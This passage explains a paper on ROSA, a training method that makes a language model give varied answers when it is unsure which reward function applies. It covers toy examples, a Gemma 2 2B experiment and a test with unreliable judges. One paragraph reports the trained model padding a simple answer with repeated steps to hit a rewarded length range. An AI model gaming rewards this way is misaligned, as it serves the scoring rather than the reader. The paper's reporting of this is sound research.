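$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Y_1, \dots, Y_n \sim \pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \rho}\left[\max_i R(Y_i)\right]$$

Suppose the user is equally likely to want Italian or Thai, and the model gives two independent answers. If it always answers Italian, it satisfies the user half the time. If it picks each cuisine with probability 50%, at least one answer is right 75% of the time. The ordinary average reward is 50% for both policies.

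The paper proves that if there are m equally likely reward functions, each with its own single correct answer, then with two or more samples the only optimal policy gives each of these answers with probability 1/m. Taking the best of several answers under a single known reward function doesn't require this variety, because a policy that always gives one correct answer is still optimal.

If the user wants Italian with probability 70% and Thai otherwise, and the model gives two answers, the best policy outputs Italian 70% of the time. With eight answers, it outputs Italian only 53% of the time, because the first few answers usually include Italian and the rest are more useful for covering Thai. The best amount of diversity therefore depends on both the uncertainty about what the user wants and the number of answers.

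The paper tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using four reward functions, each accepting only correct answers within its own range of lengths. Ordinary training mostly produced answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and solved about as many problems overall.

But a difference in length is weak evidence of a different solution. For a simple calculation with complex numbers, the paper shows one answer of 196 characters and another of 4,245. The long one repeats the same steps several times and adds general remarks about the uses of complex numbers. The policy varied its answers in the ways the reward functions rewarded, which may not be useful to a reader.

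A second experiment is closer to the problem of unreliable molecule scores. Eight judges each had a target answer for every problem, but only six, three or one of the eight had the right target, and the model had no information about which. ROSA handled the bad judges better than both ordinary training and cautious methods that used the lowest of the eight rewards or subtracted a penalty for disagreement. A model trained with these judges also had a higher pass@k on 2025 AIME problems that were not in its training data.

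ROSA requires someone to specify the possible reward functions and how likely each one is, though it doesn't need a formula for how different two answers are. Eight judges provide a ready-made list of reward functions. In medicine, the list would have to cover how patients value survival, side effects and invasive treatment, and records of who survived don't contain that information.
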